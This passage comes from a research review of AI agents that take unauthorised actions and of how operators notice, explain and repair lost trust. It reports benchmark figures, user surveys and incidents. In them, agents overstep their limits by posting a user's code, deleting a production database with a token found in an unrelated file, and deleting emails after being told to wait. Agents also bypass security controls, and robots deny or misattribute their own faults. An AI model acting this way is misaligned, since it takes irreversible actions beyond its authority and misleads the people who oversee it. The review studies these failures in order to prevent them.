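Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. They found the cases on social media and forums and in news reports, legal and policy documents and research papers. For each one, they wrote down the instruction, the criteria for finishing the task and which actions the agent was not authorized to take. In one task, the user asked the agent to diagnose a programming error and allowed it to consult a forum. One agent found the correct fix but also used the user's account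 to post a reply containing sensitive code.

Each of the 44 cases became a task, and changing one feature at a time produced another 242 tasks. A variant might move the case from an office to a hospital, make the unauthorised action harmful or harmless, or put a different kind of pressure on the agent. The pressure could come from the user's instructions or from files, stored memories and messages that the agent encountered during the task.

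Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the surrounding software that lets a model use tools), for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. They used another model to judge whether each run contained one of the listed unauthorised actions. A person checked 100 runs and agreed with the model's judgment on 97.

Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2 per cent of runs, ranging from 10.5 per cent in the best configuration to 26.6 per cent in the worst. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3 per cent at the low setting and 19.1 per cent at the high one), and agents that finished the task acted without authorisation about as often as agents in general. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressure led to more unauthorised actions (23.5 per cent) than malicious instructions planted in the material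 (17.6 per cent). An organisation that guards its agents only against attackers would therefore miss many unauthorised actions.

These figures do not measure how often agents overstep in actual use, because Zhang and colleagues chose cases in which an agent had gone too far and then added pressure. They also left the unauthorised action technically possible, whereas a company might block it or require confirmation. The mix of tasks depended on which failures people had published in English and how many variants each one yielded, so it does not match the work that anyone actually delegates. The sample therefore does not support their remark that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to exceed the authorisation. Another error lowers the figures, because the judge looked only for the actions on each task's list and would have missed any others.

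The benchmark is more useful for comparing conditions. Agents that consulted the user before finishing took an unauthorised action in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for those that did not. The difference persisted after adjustment for model, harness, reasoning and subject area, though agents may have asked more often in tasks where the limit on their authority was easier to see. The simulated user also refused every proposal that went beyond the agent's authority, while Yan's participants approved between 40 and 67 per cent of such requests. Real operators would therefore approve some of these actions when asked, rather than prevent them.

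Agents also ask the user less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. Pochampally gave ten models scenarios that each proposed an action, and had them choose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The models then carried out 48 of the scenarios as tasks with simulated tools, and could question the user at any time. Every model asked less often during the tasks. In the most extreme case, the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent.

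The experiment does not show what caused the drop, because the two settings differed in several ways. For example, the models saw the proposed action only when judging it, and the tasks never mentioned permission. But the result does give operators a reason not to rely on an interview to test how an agent will act, since a robot that says it would ask before closing a valve may still close it without asking.

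### Writing limits down and enforcing them

A clearly worded policy helps models decide when to ask for approval. When Pochampally gave three of the models a written policy that settled each case, they chose correctly between acting and asking 97.3 to 100 per cent of the time, and in all six errors they asked when they didn't need to. The cases were short, invented and free of the pressures in AuthorizationBench. The result therefore supports writing limits down, but it doesn't show that an agent under pressure will keep to them.

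A designer can also put separate software between the agent and its tools to block any action the rules forbid, much as a mechanical lock prevents a valve from being turned.

The software must still recognise forbidden actions, which is difficult when the rule is in everyday language. Yan built a program to do this, in which a language model read the descriptions of 120 tools and sorted them by what they could do. In simulation, a "never" rule for one type of action missed 14 per cent of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4 per cent that it should have let through. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11 per cent but raised the false alarms to 7 per cent. Yan concludes that the sorter is not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. For a robot with a dozen functions, people can avoid this problem by sorting the functions by hand.

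### A fighter aircraft that takes control from its pilot

Some agents need authority to act without asking, because the person may be unable to answer. When the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters detects an imminent crash into the ground, it takes control, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot. Pilots fly working aircraft into the ground when they become disoriented or when hard turns make them lose consciousness. Earlier systems only gave warnings, which an unconscious pilot can't respond to.

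Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, studied why pilots accepted a system that could take control of their aircraft to avoid a collision. They surveyed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base, then interviewed each for 20 to 60 minutes and looked for common themes in the transcripts. Air University, the Air Force's centre for professional education, quotes Lyons as saying that pilots initially "did not really like" a system that took full control.

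The designers had worked from three rules, in order of priority: the system must do no harm, must not impede the pilot, and must avoid the collision. A system that put avoiding the ground first would pull up early and often and ruin low flying in combat.

Test pilots helped establish when an automatic pull-up would be too early by flying towards terrain under different conditions and pulling up at their own limit of comfort. Their anxiety ratings afterwards showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The designers used the results to define a "nuisance budget", the only period in which the system may act without approval. It begins when pilots would no longer regard an automatic pull-up as a nuisance and ends at the last moment when the aircraft could still clear the ground.

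The interviewed pilots said they trusted the system mainly because it gave no false alarms. They had also seen it work reliably in tests. Two arrow-like marks on their display move toward each other as the danger grows, so an intervention does not come as a surprise. The system then does what pilots are trained to do, a hard pull-up with the wings level. Pilots can also switch the system off.

These are fifteen people's accounts of their own trust, so they can't show how much each feature contributed. Test pilots with long experience of a system also know it far better than most users will. Several of the researchers worked for the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, which had helped to develop the system. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) later studied the question by interviewing F-16 pilots while the system was in use.

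Lyons and colleagues also warn about too much trust. A pilot who believes that the system will always intervene may fly more aggressively, and the marks on the display could make this easier by showing exactly how close to the ground the aircraft can go. The system's designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before.

The Air Force and the pilots know beforehand when the system will take the controls, what it will do and that it will hand control back. The takeover is therefore not a violation, even though it is a much bigger intrusion than borrowing a helper in a rescue game. RescueBot's order to HelperBot met none of these conditions, and the operator was awake and able to answer.

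Few teams can define their exceptions as precisely. The aircraft's computer can calculate whether a pull-up will clear a hill, but a rescue robot has to estimate from camera images how badly a person is hurt. The more vaguely an exception is defined, the more easily the agent can treat a situation as an emergency when asking for approval is inconvenient.

### Authority limits for a rescue team

The following table gives an invented example of limits for a team like the one in Kroon's game, with an operator, RescueBot and HelperBot. The rows run from actions the team can easily undo to those it cannot.

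| What RescueBot may want to do | Can the team undo it? | How urgent is it? | Effect on other members | Rule | If the operator cannot be reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search a building in its own half of the area | Yes | Low | None | Act, then report | Same rule |
| Search in the operator's half | Yes | Low | Two members may search the same place | Announce it and act after 20 seconds unless vetoed | Stay in its own half |
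| Call HelperBot to lift a rock | Yes, apart from the lost time | Low | The operator loses a helper | Ask | Leave the rock and keep searching |
| Call HelperBot to carry a critically injured victim | Only in part | High | The operator loses a helper | Ask | Call HelperBot if it is idle, and send it back afterwards |
| Remove a beam that may be holding up a wall | No | Varies | A collapse could injure anyone inside | Ask | Mark the place and wait |
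| Pull a victim away from spreading fire | No | Seconds matter | Little | Act, then report | Same rule |

RescueBot acts alone where the team can reverse the action and nobody else's work depends on it. If a mistake would slightly delay another member, the operator gets a chance to object. RescueBot must ask before it takes a helper away or does something permanent that could hurt people. The fire is the one exception because, as on the aircraft, an answer would come too late.

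The column on other members needs the most care, because an agent may not consider them unless someone tells it to in writing. In Pochampally's matched scenarios, the models became less willing to act when an action was irreversible, but whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. Each comparison used only three families of scenarios, so this may not hold for other kinds of work.

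The rows are deliberately narrower than Yan's four categories. A single rule for "using HelperBot" would cover both the rock and the dying victim, and an operator choosing one answer for both would probably choose "ask". Half of the rows still require RescueBot to ask, but they also specify what it does if no one answers.

That last column needs a definition of "cannot be reached", or RescueBot could gain authority by calling when the operator is busy. Suppose the operator counts as unreachable when the operator's radio sends no automatic receipt for two calls made thirty seconds apart. If the radio confirms receipt but the operator doesn't answer, RescueBot must treat the operator as busy and keep waiting. The countdown for a veto also starts only when the radio has confirmed the message. Once contact returns, the extra authority ends and RescueBot reports what it did in the meantime.

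Under this definition, an operator who is busy for ten minutes could leave a critically injured victim waiting even though HelperBot is free. The team could let RescueBot call HelperBot after two minutes of silence, but it would then be treating silence as approval in the case where taking the helper away might hurt the operator most. The operator should consider both possible mistakes and make that choice before the mission.

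HelperBot needs a matching rule. Ibrahim and Li (2026) propose in *Overlaying Governance* that authority should narrow each time one agent passes it to another, and that every action should be traceable to the person who first granted it. They tested this in software, using formal proofs and speed measurements, but did not test it with operators. In the rescue team, HelperBot would come only if RescueBot's call included the operator's approval or a record of the two unanswered calls. If HelperBot came to carry a victim, it could not then clear beams at RescueBot's request.

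Under these limits, the bypass in Kroon's experiment was unauthorized, because the operator was available in the chat and no row allows RescueBot to call HelperBot without asking when the operator is available.

The times in the table are guesses, and a real team could replace them with measurements, as the Air Force did with its pilots. In a drill, the operator would carry a stretcher or talk to a victim while requests came in, and an observer would time the answers. If a busy operator needs forty seconds to object, a twenty-second countdown will end before they can do so.

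## How the operator notices, explains and judges an unapproved action

Clear limits show whether an agent overstepped, but they don't determine how the operator will react. An operator who never learns that a robot closed a valve without approval loses no trust over it. If the operator does find out, they may blame the robot, the engineers who set it up or a bad radio link, and their response will depend on which explanation they choose.

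### The stages of a violation

Organisational psychologists described most of this process in employees who felt let down by an employer. *When employees feel betrayed* (Morrison and Robinson, 1997) starts from the psychological contract, an employee's beliefs about what the employee and the organisation owe each other. It uses "violation" for the anger and betrayal that employees often feel when they believe the organisation has failed to keep an obligation, and it models how they make sense of events before they feel that way. *Qualitative differences in the mindsets associated with dual nature of normative commitment* explains that Morrison and Robinson call the recognition of an unmet obligation alone a "breach". Research on trust in machines usually applies "violation" to the event itself, so the term needs translating between the two literatures.

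Applied to an operator and the plant robot, the stages look like this:

| Stage | What happens at the plant |
|---|---|
| Expectation | The operator believes that the robot will ask before it touches a valve |
| Crossing the limit | The robot closes a valve without asking |
| Noticing | The operator sees the valve change on a screen, or hears about it from the technician the next day |
| Looking for a cause | The operator reads the log or calls the engineers |
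| Judging | The operator decides that the robot confuses valves (ability) or does not keep to its rules (integrity) |
| Changing behaviour | The operator watches the robot more closely, restricts it or stops using it |

An operator may not notice a small violation, and so may never explain or judge it. Vantilborgh, Bidee and colleagues (2016), in *Antecedents of Psychological Contract Breach*, summarise Morrison and Robinson's argument that people notice an unmet obligation only when the shortfall passes a threshold. That would fit the rescue game, where some players may have missed the bypass.

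Mood may affect how readily people perceive a breach. Vantilborgh and colleagues collected 289 daily surveys from 42 volunteers in a Belgian youth organisation, then surveyed other volunteers and paid employees weekly. People who had more say over their tasks felt better and were less likely to report a breach. Bad moods made such reports more likely, but only in the short term. An overworked operator might therefore judge the same valve closure more harshly, but would also have less time to notice it.

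Morrison and Robinson also distinguish two ways an obligation can go unmet: reneging, where the organisation is unable or unwilling to deliver what it owes, and incongruence, where the two sides understood the obligation differently. If the robot had a rule to ask about valves, closing one without asking resembles reneging. If the operator said "keep the corridor safe" and assumed that valves were off limits, closing one is a case of incongruence, and a better-behaved robot might have done the same.

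### Regret about an email that the user asked for

Software agents easily produce incongruence. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer-science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can edit files, run commands and send messages. Each student completed five everyday tasks in a session of about 45 minutes, using made-up documents and a test email account. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven questions. The average ratings for three of these questions appear below.

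| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a course | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students wanted the agent to ask about the email far more than about any other task, and each difference was significant. Their trust was also significantly lower for the email than for every other task except the schedule. All 20 commented that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, in which the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without explicit permission. In a milder case, eight students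 were surprised that the agent had saved a file in their folder during the scheduling task. One complained that it had "failed to mention" the file.

However, the agent probably had approval to send the email. The task was to draft *and send* it, and one student began a complaint with "Even though I prompted OpenClaw to send the email once written". That student still thought the agent should have stopped for a review. The students had a limit in mind that they had not included in their instructions, and they objected when the agent crossed it. An operator can likewise lose trust in an agent even when the log shows that it had permission.

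Regret was strongest for the email, but the email also had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so it is the weakest evidence of regret about *successful* work. Some students may have trusted the agent less because they disliked what it wrote. Pochampally and colleagues also inferred regret from comments rather than measuring it on a rating scale. Many of those comments answered a question about the most confusing or risky part of the task, and that question can prompt a complaint even from a satisfied user.

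The experiment also cannot identify what made the email different. It was the only task in which the agent did something that reached another person, and it was also irreversible. The submission check had nominally higher stakes, but the agent only named a file and left the student to submit it. All the students did the tasks in the same order, and none used a version of the agent that showed a preview. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge these limits and conclude more narrowly that high stakes alone do not produce the reaction.

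Wanting a say also differs from wanting to refuse, since people in Yan's permission experiment approved many of the overreaching requests that reached them.

### Failures that users report on Reddit

The students sat in front of the agent and learned within minutes what it had done. People who leave an agent running for hours may find out much later. Their accounts are the main source on what it is like when an agent acts without approval in ordinary use.

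In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. From samples of these posts they built MANDATE, a taxonomy of 23 kinds of failure in seven groups. It covers only failures in how an agent handled delegated work and excludes complaints that the agent was not good enough at a task. They then used a language model to apply the taxonomy to the whole collection, and identified 6,623 failure instances in 4,367 posts.

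Four of the categories bear directly on authority:

| What the agent did | Instances | Share of all failure instances |
|---|---|---|
| Took on work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential action without needed confirmation | 276 | 4.2% |
| Bypassed a safety or security control | 88 | 1.3% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |

The first three rows do not add up to a total for unapproved actions, because MANDATE has a separate category for ignoring explicit instructions, which accounts for 13.0 per cent of instances. Its definition gives "ask before editing" as an example of such an instruction, so an agent that was told this and edited a file without asking would be counted in that category.

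Each percentage is one kind of complaint's share of all complaints, so it does not measure how often agents overstep per task or per user. Nobody knows how many tasks the Reddit users delegated without incident. People also choose what to post, and a deleted folder makes a better story than an unnecessary question, so the table does not show that agents overstep six times as often as they ask needlessly. The users wrote mostly about coding and could only report failures they had noticed. The language model's labels were usually right when checked against human annotators, but it missed about a third of the failures they had found.

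Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, most of whom worked in software engineering or research. Respondents read short scenarios of five kinds of failure and said whether they had experienced each one. The share who had experienced a kind of failure did not correlate with how often it appeared on Reddit (rho = 0.031).

Participants' memories also gave an incomplete picture of how agents had failed them. Before seeing any scenarios, they had to describe a time when an agent let them down, and only 36 of the 73 gave a specific account of a delegation failure. None of them mentioned excessive flattery, for example, although 13 of the 16 people who later read a scenario about it said it had happened to them. An organisation that asks its operators about incidents in general terms will probably hear about only a few kinds of incident.

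### Severe failures seem harder to notice

Participants rated each failure from 1 to 5 for how severe it was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 categories, they tended to rate more severe failures as harder to notice (rho = -0.61, p = 0.002). Acting without needed confirmation, bypassing security controls and giving sub-agents too much authority were among the severe and hard-to-notice failures. Needless questions were near the other extreme, averaging 1.93 for severity, compared with 4.24 for bypassing a security control.

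This finding reflects opinions, since participants judged how noticeable a failure would be after reading a description of it. Nobody tested whether they would have caught it. The correlation could arise because a failure seems worse when it could go undetected, or because an easily noticed failure does little damage before someone stops it.

Participants were more likely to say they had experienced the kinds of failure that they rated as easier to notice (rho = 0.46). This suggests that reports understate the failures that matter most for authority. Only 5 of 17 participants said an agent of theirs had bypassed a security control, but some of the other 12 may have had this happen without finding out.

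How soon an operator notices an unapproved action depends on how the organisation oversees its agents. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering it as it happens. If an agent closes a valve without approval, an operator who only audits will find out after the pressure has risen, however good the records are. Real-time monitoring helps only if the operator can read the events quickly enough and can stop the agent.

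### Why the operator's explanation matters

Once the operator has noticed the action, trust depends largely on what they think caused it. Tomlinson and Mayer (2009), in *The Role of Causal Attribution Dimensions in Trust Repair*, proposed that three features of the perceived cause explain when someone's trustworthiness needs repair and how that person can repair it. They took these features from Weiner's (1985) work on how people explain success and failure, *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*. Locus is whether the cause lies within the party concerned or outside it, controllability is whether someone could have prevented it, and stability is whether it is likely to persist. Weiner linked stability to changes in what people expect, and all three features to how they feel.

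For the closed valve, the operator might arrive at any of these explanations:

| Explanation | Locus | Controllability | Stability | Likely judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The radio turned "don't close it" into "close it" | Outside the robot | The robot could not prevent it | Low, if the fault was a passing one | Little change in trust |
| The robot mistook this valve for one it may close | Inside | The robot could not prevent it | High until someone fixes the recognition | Lower ability |
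| The robot recognised the valve and skipped the request to save time | Inside | The robot could have asked | High | Lower integrity |
| An engineer had loaded an old set of rules | Outside | The engineer could have prevented it | High until someone replaces the rules | Less trust in the engineers |

After the same closure, the operator can therefore lose almost no trust in the robot or most of it, depending on how they explain what happened. Whether the explanation is correct also matters. An operator who wrongly blames the radio will send a faulty robot back to the valves, and one who wrongly blames the robot may lose a useful machine and keep a faulty radio.

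Controllability is hard to apply to machines. People blame a colleague who skipped a step because the colleague could have done otherwise. For a robot, the operator can check whether it could have asked for approval but acted without asking. If so, the unapproved action is some evidence of whether the robot keeps to its rules, and the operator doesn't have to assume anything about its intentions. Stability is also hard to judge. An agent built on a language model can respond differently to the same request on different days, so a fault may be permanent even if the agent behaves well the next five times.

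Tomlinson, Nelson and Langlinais (2021) tested this sequence between people in *A cognitive process model of trust repair*. Their two experiments supported the predicted sequence, which draws on attribution, both after extensive apologies and after compensation and structural changes.

The evidence on agents covers how people notice and react to a violation better than how they explain it. Kroon reports players' trust before and after the bypass, but not what they thought caused it. Pochampally and colleagues observed expectations and reactions, and Mittal and colleagues asked about noticing and about what users do next. Neither team had users rate the locus, controllability or stability of the cause. The table above therefore applies a theory about people to agents. An experiment could test it fairly easily by giving operators the same violation with different explanations.

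### What users do afterwards

Most people in Mittal and colleagues' survey had not given up on agents. On five-point scales, those who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less severe than people who thought it plausible but had never experienced it, and were 0.87 points more willing to keep delegating. Bypassing a security control put people off delegating significantly more than the other failures did, with an average willingness of 2.14.

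The survey does not show that a violation makes users more trusting, because it recruited people who use agents often, and anyone who had a bad experience and quit was unlikely to be in it. Users who had experienced a violation may also have been thinking of a mild case, while the others were judging only the scenario. And someone may keep using an agent they distrust because the work has to be done.

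Users' remedies suggest a good deal of distrust. One participant, whose agent had overstepped its task, discarded all of its changes, redid the fix by hand and began to review every change "rather than trusting the agent's summary". But the same person called the failure slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. Among people who had experienced a failure, new instructions were the most common long-term remedy, at 36 per cent. Users tended to change the agent's permissions after it exceeded its authority, and to check its work themselves after it gave a misleading report. Overall, they monitored and restricted their agents more often than they abandoned them.

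### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026, Jer Crane wrote on the social network X that an agent had deleted the production database of his company, PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, it was doing routine work in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. It looked for another access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The volume held live customer data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

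Crane expected the agent to stay within the test environment and leave any destructive action to a person. When the agent crossed that limit, nobody had time to intervene. According to an analysis quoted in Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, human review does not stop failures that happen at machine speed and at best explains them afterwards.

Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion. The agent answered that it had guessed this would affect only the test environment, had not checked, and had broken the rules it was given. Crane presented this answer as a written confession, and it spread widely as one.

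A language model generated the reply in response to an accusing question. The model could draw on the session record, but it has no reliable way to examine what produced its earlier choice, and it would probably have written something equally fluent if the real cause had been different. An investigator can check a log to see whether the agent looked up what the token controlled before using it, but can't confirm from a log that it "guessed". The reply also cited a rule against destructive commands in Git, the system programmers use to track changes to code, but deleting a volume at a hosting company is not a Git command. An investigator would have to read the actual rules to know what they forbade.

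The reply also leaves unclear how to judge the agent. Wrongly guessing which data a command affects suggests poor ability, while using a token that nobody had given it for the task suggests poor integrity. Crane's post also blamed Cursor's safeguards and Railway's design.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, publicly confirmed the deletion and said the token had full permissions. Crane's account is the only source for the instructions, the credential problem and the agent's search for a token.

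### Summer Yue's inbox

Two months earlier, Summer Yue had lost control of an OpenClaw agent while she was watching it. Yue worked on AI alignment at Meta, trying to make AI systems do what people intend. She posted on X that she had asked the agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting emails anyway. Messages from her phone telling it to stop had no effect, and she had to run to the computer it was on to shut it down.

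Her expectation came from weeks in which the same arrangement had worked on a small test inbox, and she wrote that this had made her overconfident. She noticed the violation almost at once, which saved many of her emails, but this was not enough because she had no working way to stop the agent from where she was.

Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software saves space by replacing the older part of a long session with a summary, and that her instruction to wait was lost in the process. If she was right, the cause was in the agent's software and was stable, because any sufficiently long job could trigger it again. The failure would count against the agent's ability to keep an instruction, but hardly at all against its integrity. Yue also called it a rookie mistake, attributing part of the cause to herself.

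When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated it. This reply contradicts her explanation if it is treated as evidence of what happened during the deletions. But her question had just told the agent what the instruction was, so it could say it remembered the rule whether or not the rule had been available during the deletions. Yue's published screenshots support what she and the agent wrote, but the role of compaction rests on her account. Confirming it would require the text the model received just before the first deletion.

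### Questions for an investigator

The operator's first explanation of an unapproved action is often a guess made under stress, and the agent's explanation is no more reliable. An investigator should work from records and answer five questions.

- Was there a limit? The investigator needs the exact wording that applied at the time, before anyone tidied it up. If the operator only assumed that the agent would ask, the remedy is to write the limit down, and the agent did not disobey anything.
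- Was it conveyed? A rule in a staff handbook does nothing for an agent that never received the handbook. The same goes for a rule that an engineer saved in the wrong project, or that the operator gave to one agent and not to the one that acted.
- Was it still available to the agent when it acted? For a language-model agent, this means recovering the text the model had in front of it at that moment, including any summary of earlier messages. For a robot it may mean checking which version of the rules was loaded. If the limit was missing, punishing or retraining the agent won't help much.
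- Was the action reversible, and did anyone know that beforehand? PocketOS's backups were stored in the same volume as the data, so the one command removed both. Railway later managed to restore the data, but the agent had no basis for counting on that.
- Who else contributed? At PocketOS, someone had left a token with full permissions in a file that the agent could read, and Railway's interface carried out the deletion without a delay, which the company has since added. At the plant, the list might include the engineer who set the robot's rules, the manager who cut the control room to one person, and the operator who had approved similar closures all week without looking.

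## Explaining, apologising and promising

An investigation can take days, but the operator will want to hear from the agent at once. The best-known advice on what to say comes from research on trust between people. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) found that apologies repaired trust better after violations of competence, while denials worked better after violations of integrity. The usual explanation is that people forgive one lapse of skill, since even skilled people have bad days, but treat one lapse of integrity as a sign of bad character. Apologising for a lapse of integrity therefore confirms the evidence of bad character.

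An unapproved action counts against an agent's integrity if it could have asked and didn't, and against its ability if it failed to recognise that it had to ask. Operators often can't tell which at first. If they suspect the agent of ignoring the rule, the advice implies that the agent should deny it. That would usually be a lie, because the agent did act, and the log would show that it did. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) also note in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* that some studies of robots found the same pattern as in people and others found the opposite.

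Four kinds of verbal repair appear in most of this research. The third column below follows Esterwood's *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), and the last column adds how each is most likely to fail after an unapproved action.

| Repair | What the agent claims | How it should restore trust | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Something else was to blame | The operator blames something else | The log shows that the agent did it |
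| Explanation | The event had a particular cause | The operator understands what happened | The cause is wrong, or is worse than the operator feared |
| Apology | The agent regrets the event | The operator forgives the agent | The operator doesn't believe that a machine has regrets |
| Promise | The agent will act differently | The operator looks ahead and forgets the past | The agent does it again |

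### Denials and convenient excuses

Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, tested a denial that was plainly false. They recruited 400 people online for a simulated warehouse job in which a robot fetched ten boxes and the participant checked each serial number. In one of the five groups, the robot made no mistakes. In the other four, it brought the wrong box three times, and after each mistake it apologised, promised to do better, denied the mistake or stayed silent, depending on the group. When denying a mistake, the robot said it had picked the correct box, "so something else must have gone wrong", although participants could see that the numbers didn't match.

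Esterwood summarises an earlier study with the same warehouse task, in which denials were consistently the least effective repair after three violations. One would expect this when people can check the facts for themselves.

A denial can also be true, for instance if a radio fault garbled the operator's order. But blaming something else may restore trust whether or not the claim is true. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions during a navigation task. Blaming outside factors repaired trust most, and attributing the departure to a failure of integrity repaired it least. A company that chose its robot's messages by how much trust they restored would therefore end up with a robot that blames outside factors even when it is at fault.

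### A robot that explained why it left the route

Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, studied a robot that abandoned an agreed plan. Each of their 82 participants, mostly students, followed a four-legged robot through a virtual landscape. They had to reach a drop zone before a supply helicopter arrived, and on the way they counted barrels that might hide explosives. The robot's job was to find the fastest safe route. But participants had seen the planned route on a map and in a video, and had been told to follow it strictly because the team had arranged it with the pilot.

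On a training mission, the robot kept to the plan and crossed a river by the bridge. On the next mission, it turned off the route before the river came into view. It said nothing to half the participants and told the others that it had found a faster route "because the river had dried up". At the end, half of each group read that the shortcut had got them there two minutes early. The rest read that quicksand had blocked the way and that they had missed the helicopter.

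Participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 7. Ratings fell when the robot turned without explanation and held steady when it explained the turn. The gap between the two conditions was 1.2 points just after the turn and had narrowed to 0.8 by the end of the mission, when it was still significant. Eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in scores an effect accounts for, was 0.14 for the explanation's effect on how ratings changed over time.

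The outcome had a larger influence, with an eta squared of 0.28. Once participants knew how the mission had ended, those whose shortcut had worked rated the robot 1.6 points higher than those who had run into the quicksand. After a failure, ratings dropped by about as much with the explanation as without it.

This is evidence that explaining prevents a loss of trust more than that it repairs one, because the robot gave its reason as it turned, before trust had fallen. Nobody in the silent group got an explanation later, so the experiment can't show whether a late one would have helped. Trust in that group did recover when the shortcut worked, even though that may only have been luck.

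The explanation also kept trust steady when it was wrong. Participants who were about to run into quicksand heard the same sentence about the dry river as those who were about to cross safely, and the two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly just before they learned the outcome. People trusted the robot because it had a plausible reason, which they had no way to check.

The robot that explained itself also gave spoken updates throughout both missions, while the other never spoke, so its voice may have contributed to the result. Kox and colleagues reply that the updates made no difference in training, when everything went to plan. Participants changed their ratings of ability more than their ratings of integrity, so they seem to have judged the turn more as poor navigation than as a broken rule.

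Participants were the robot's peers, not its supervisors, and could not stop it or reply to it. Kox and colleagues recommend that a robot ask permission before departing from a plan, or that the team agree beforehand when it may do so. Operators should insist on this, because a robot that has time to explain a turn usually has time to ask permission for it.

There is less evidence that an explanation helps once trust has fallen. In the firefighting game by Webb and colleagues, the robot's explanation helped trust recover but did not reduce the initial loss. The two results may differ because the robot by the river was offering its partner something better, while the one in the fire was leaving its partner without help.

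Players who got the reason also rated the robot higher for integrity and for acting as part of the team after the game than before it, while the other players rated it lower on both. But scores on the full trust questionnaire fell almost as much with the reason (5.8 points) as without it (6.4 points). Only the larger fall was statistically significant (p = 0.047, against 0.090), which is weak evidence that the explanation protected trust.

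### When the honest explanation is a choice

An explanation can do harm if the agent made a decision the operator would never have accepted. In a 2025 experiment by Kox and colleagues, 44 students each went on two virtual patrols behind a partner who was meant to detect explosives. The partner was a robot for half of the students and a human soldier for the other half. On each patrol, an explosive went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone. After one explosion, the partner said its sensor had been too weak. After the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time, and that it knew this had exposed the participant to danger.

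The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

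Perceived benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels after the partner blamed its sensor, but when it admitted making a choice, integrity stayed low and benevolence fell further. The two patterns differed significantly (eta squared = 0.17). It made no difference whether the partner was a robot or a human.

The comparison is imperfect because only the error message included an admission of failure ("I failed to advise you correctly"), so some of its advantage may have come from sounding like an apology. Some participants also blamed the sensor rather than the partner, even when the partner was a robot with the sensor built in. Every participant received an explanation, so some of the recovery may have been due to the passing of time.

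This experiment is still the best guide to what happens when an agent admits that it skipped a request for approval to save time. It suggests that the admission won't restore the operator's view of the agent's integrity. I wouldn't call that a failure of the message, because an operator who learns that the agent puts speed above the rules should think less of its integrity.

The experiment also shows why designers can't choose which cause a message gives based on how it affects trust. A robot that blamed every deliberate shortcut on a sensor fault would regain more trust than an honest one.

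### What "sorry" adds

An apology can have up to six parts: regret, an explanation, an acknowledgement of responsibility, an offer to put things right, a promise and a request for forgiveness. The 2021 experiment by Kox and colleagues, in which an artificial teammate missed an approaching enemy, tested regret and explanation. All 66 participants heard the teammate admit that its advice had been wrong. Depending on the group, it then added a reason (the enemy was carrying an ally's weapon), the words "I am really sorry", both or neither.

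Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 5.06 to 4.01 after the enemy appeared and rose to 4.44 after the message. The rise was significant in the group that heard both regret and a reason (p < 0.001) and borderline in the group that heard regret alone (p = 0.056). It was not significant in the groups that heard only the reason or neither. Kox and colleagues concluded that regret is crucial, but its effect on how trust changed was small, with an eta squared of 0.06, compared with 0.46 for the general fall and rise across all groups.

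The groups also differed before the teammate said anything. Everyone had played the same game until then, but trust had fallen furthest among the people who were about to hear both parts. A group that scores unusually low by chance will tend to score higher next time, whatever it is told. At the end, people who had heard neither part trusted the teammate more than those who had heard both.

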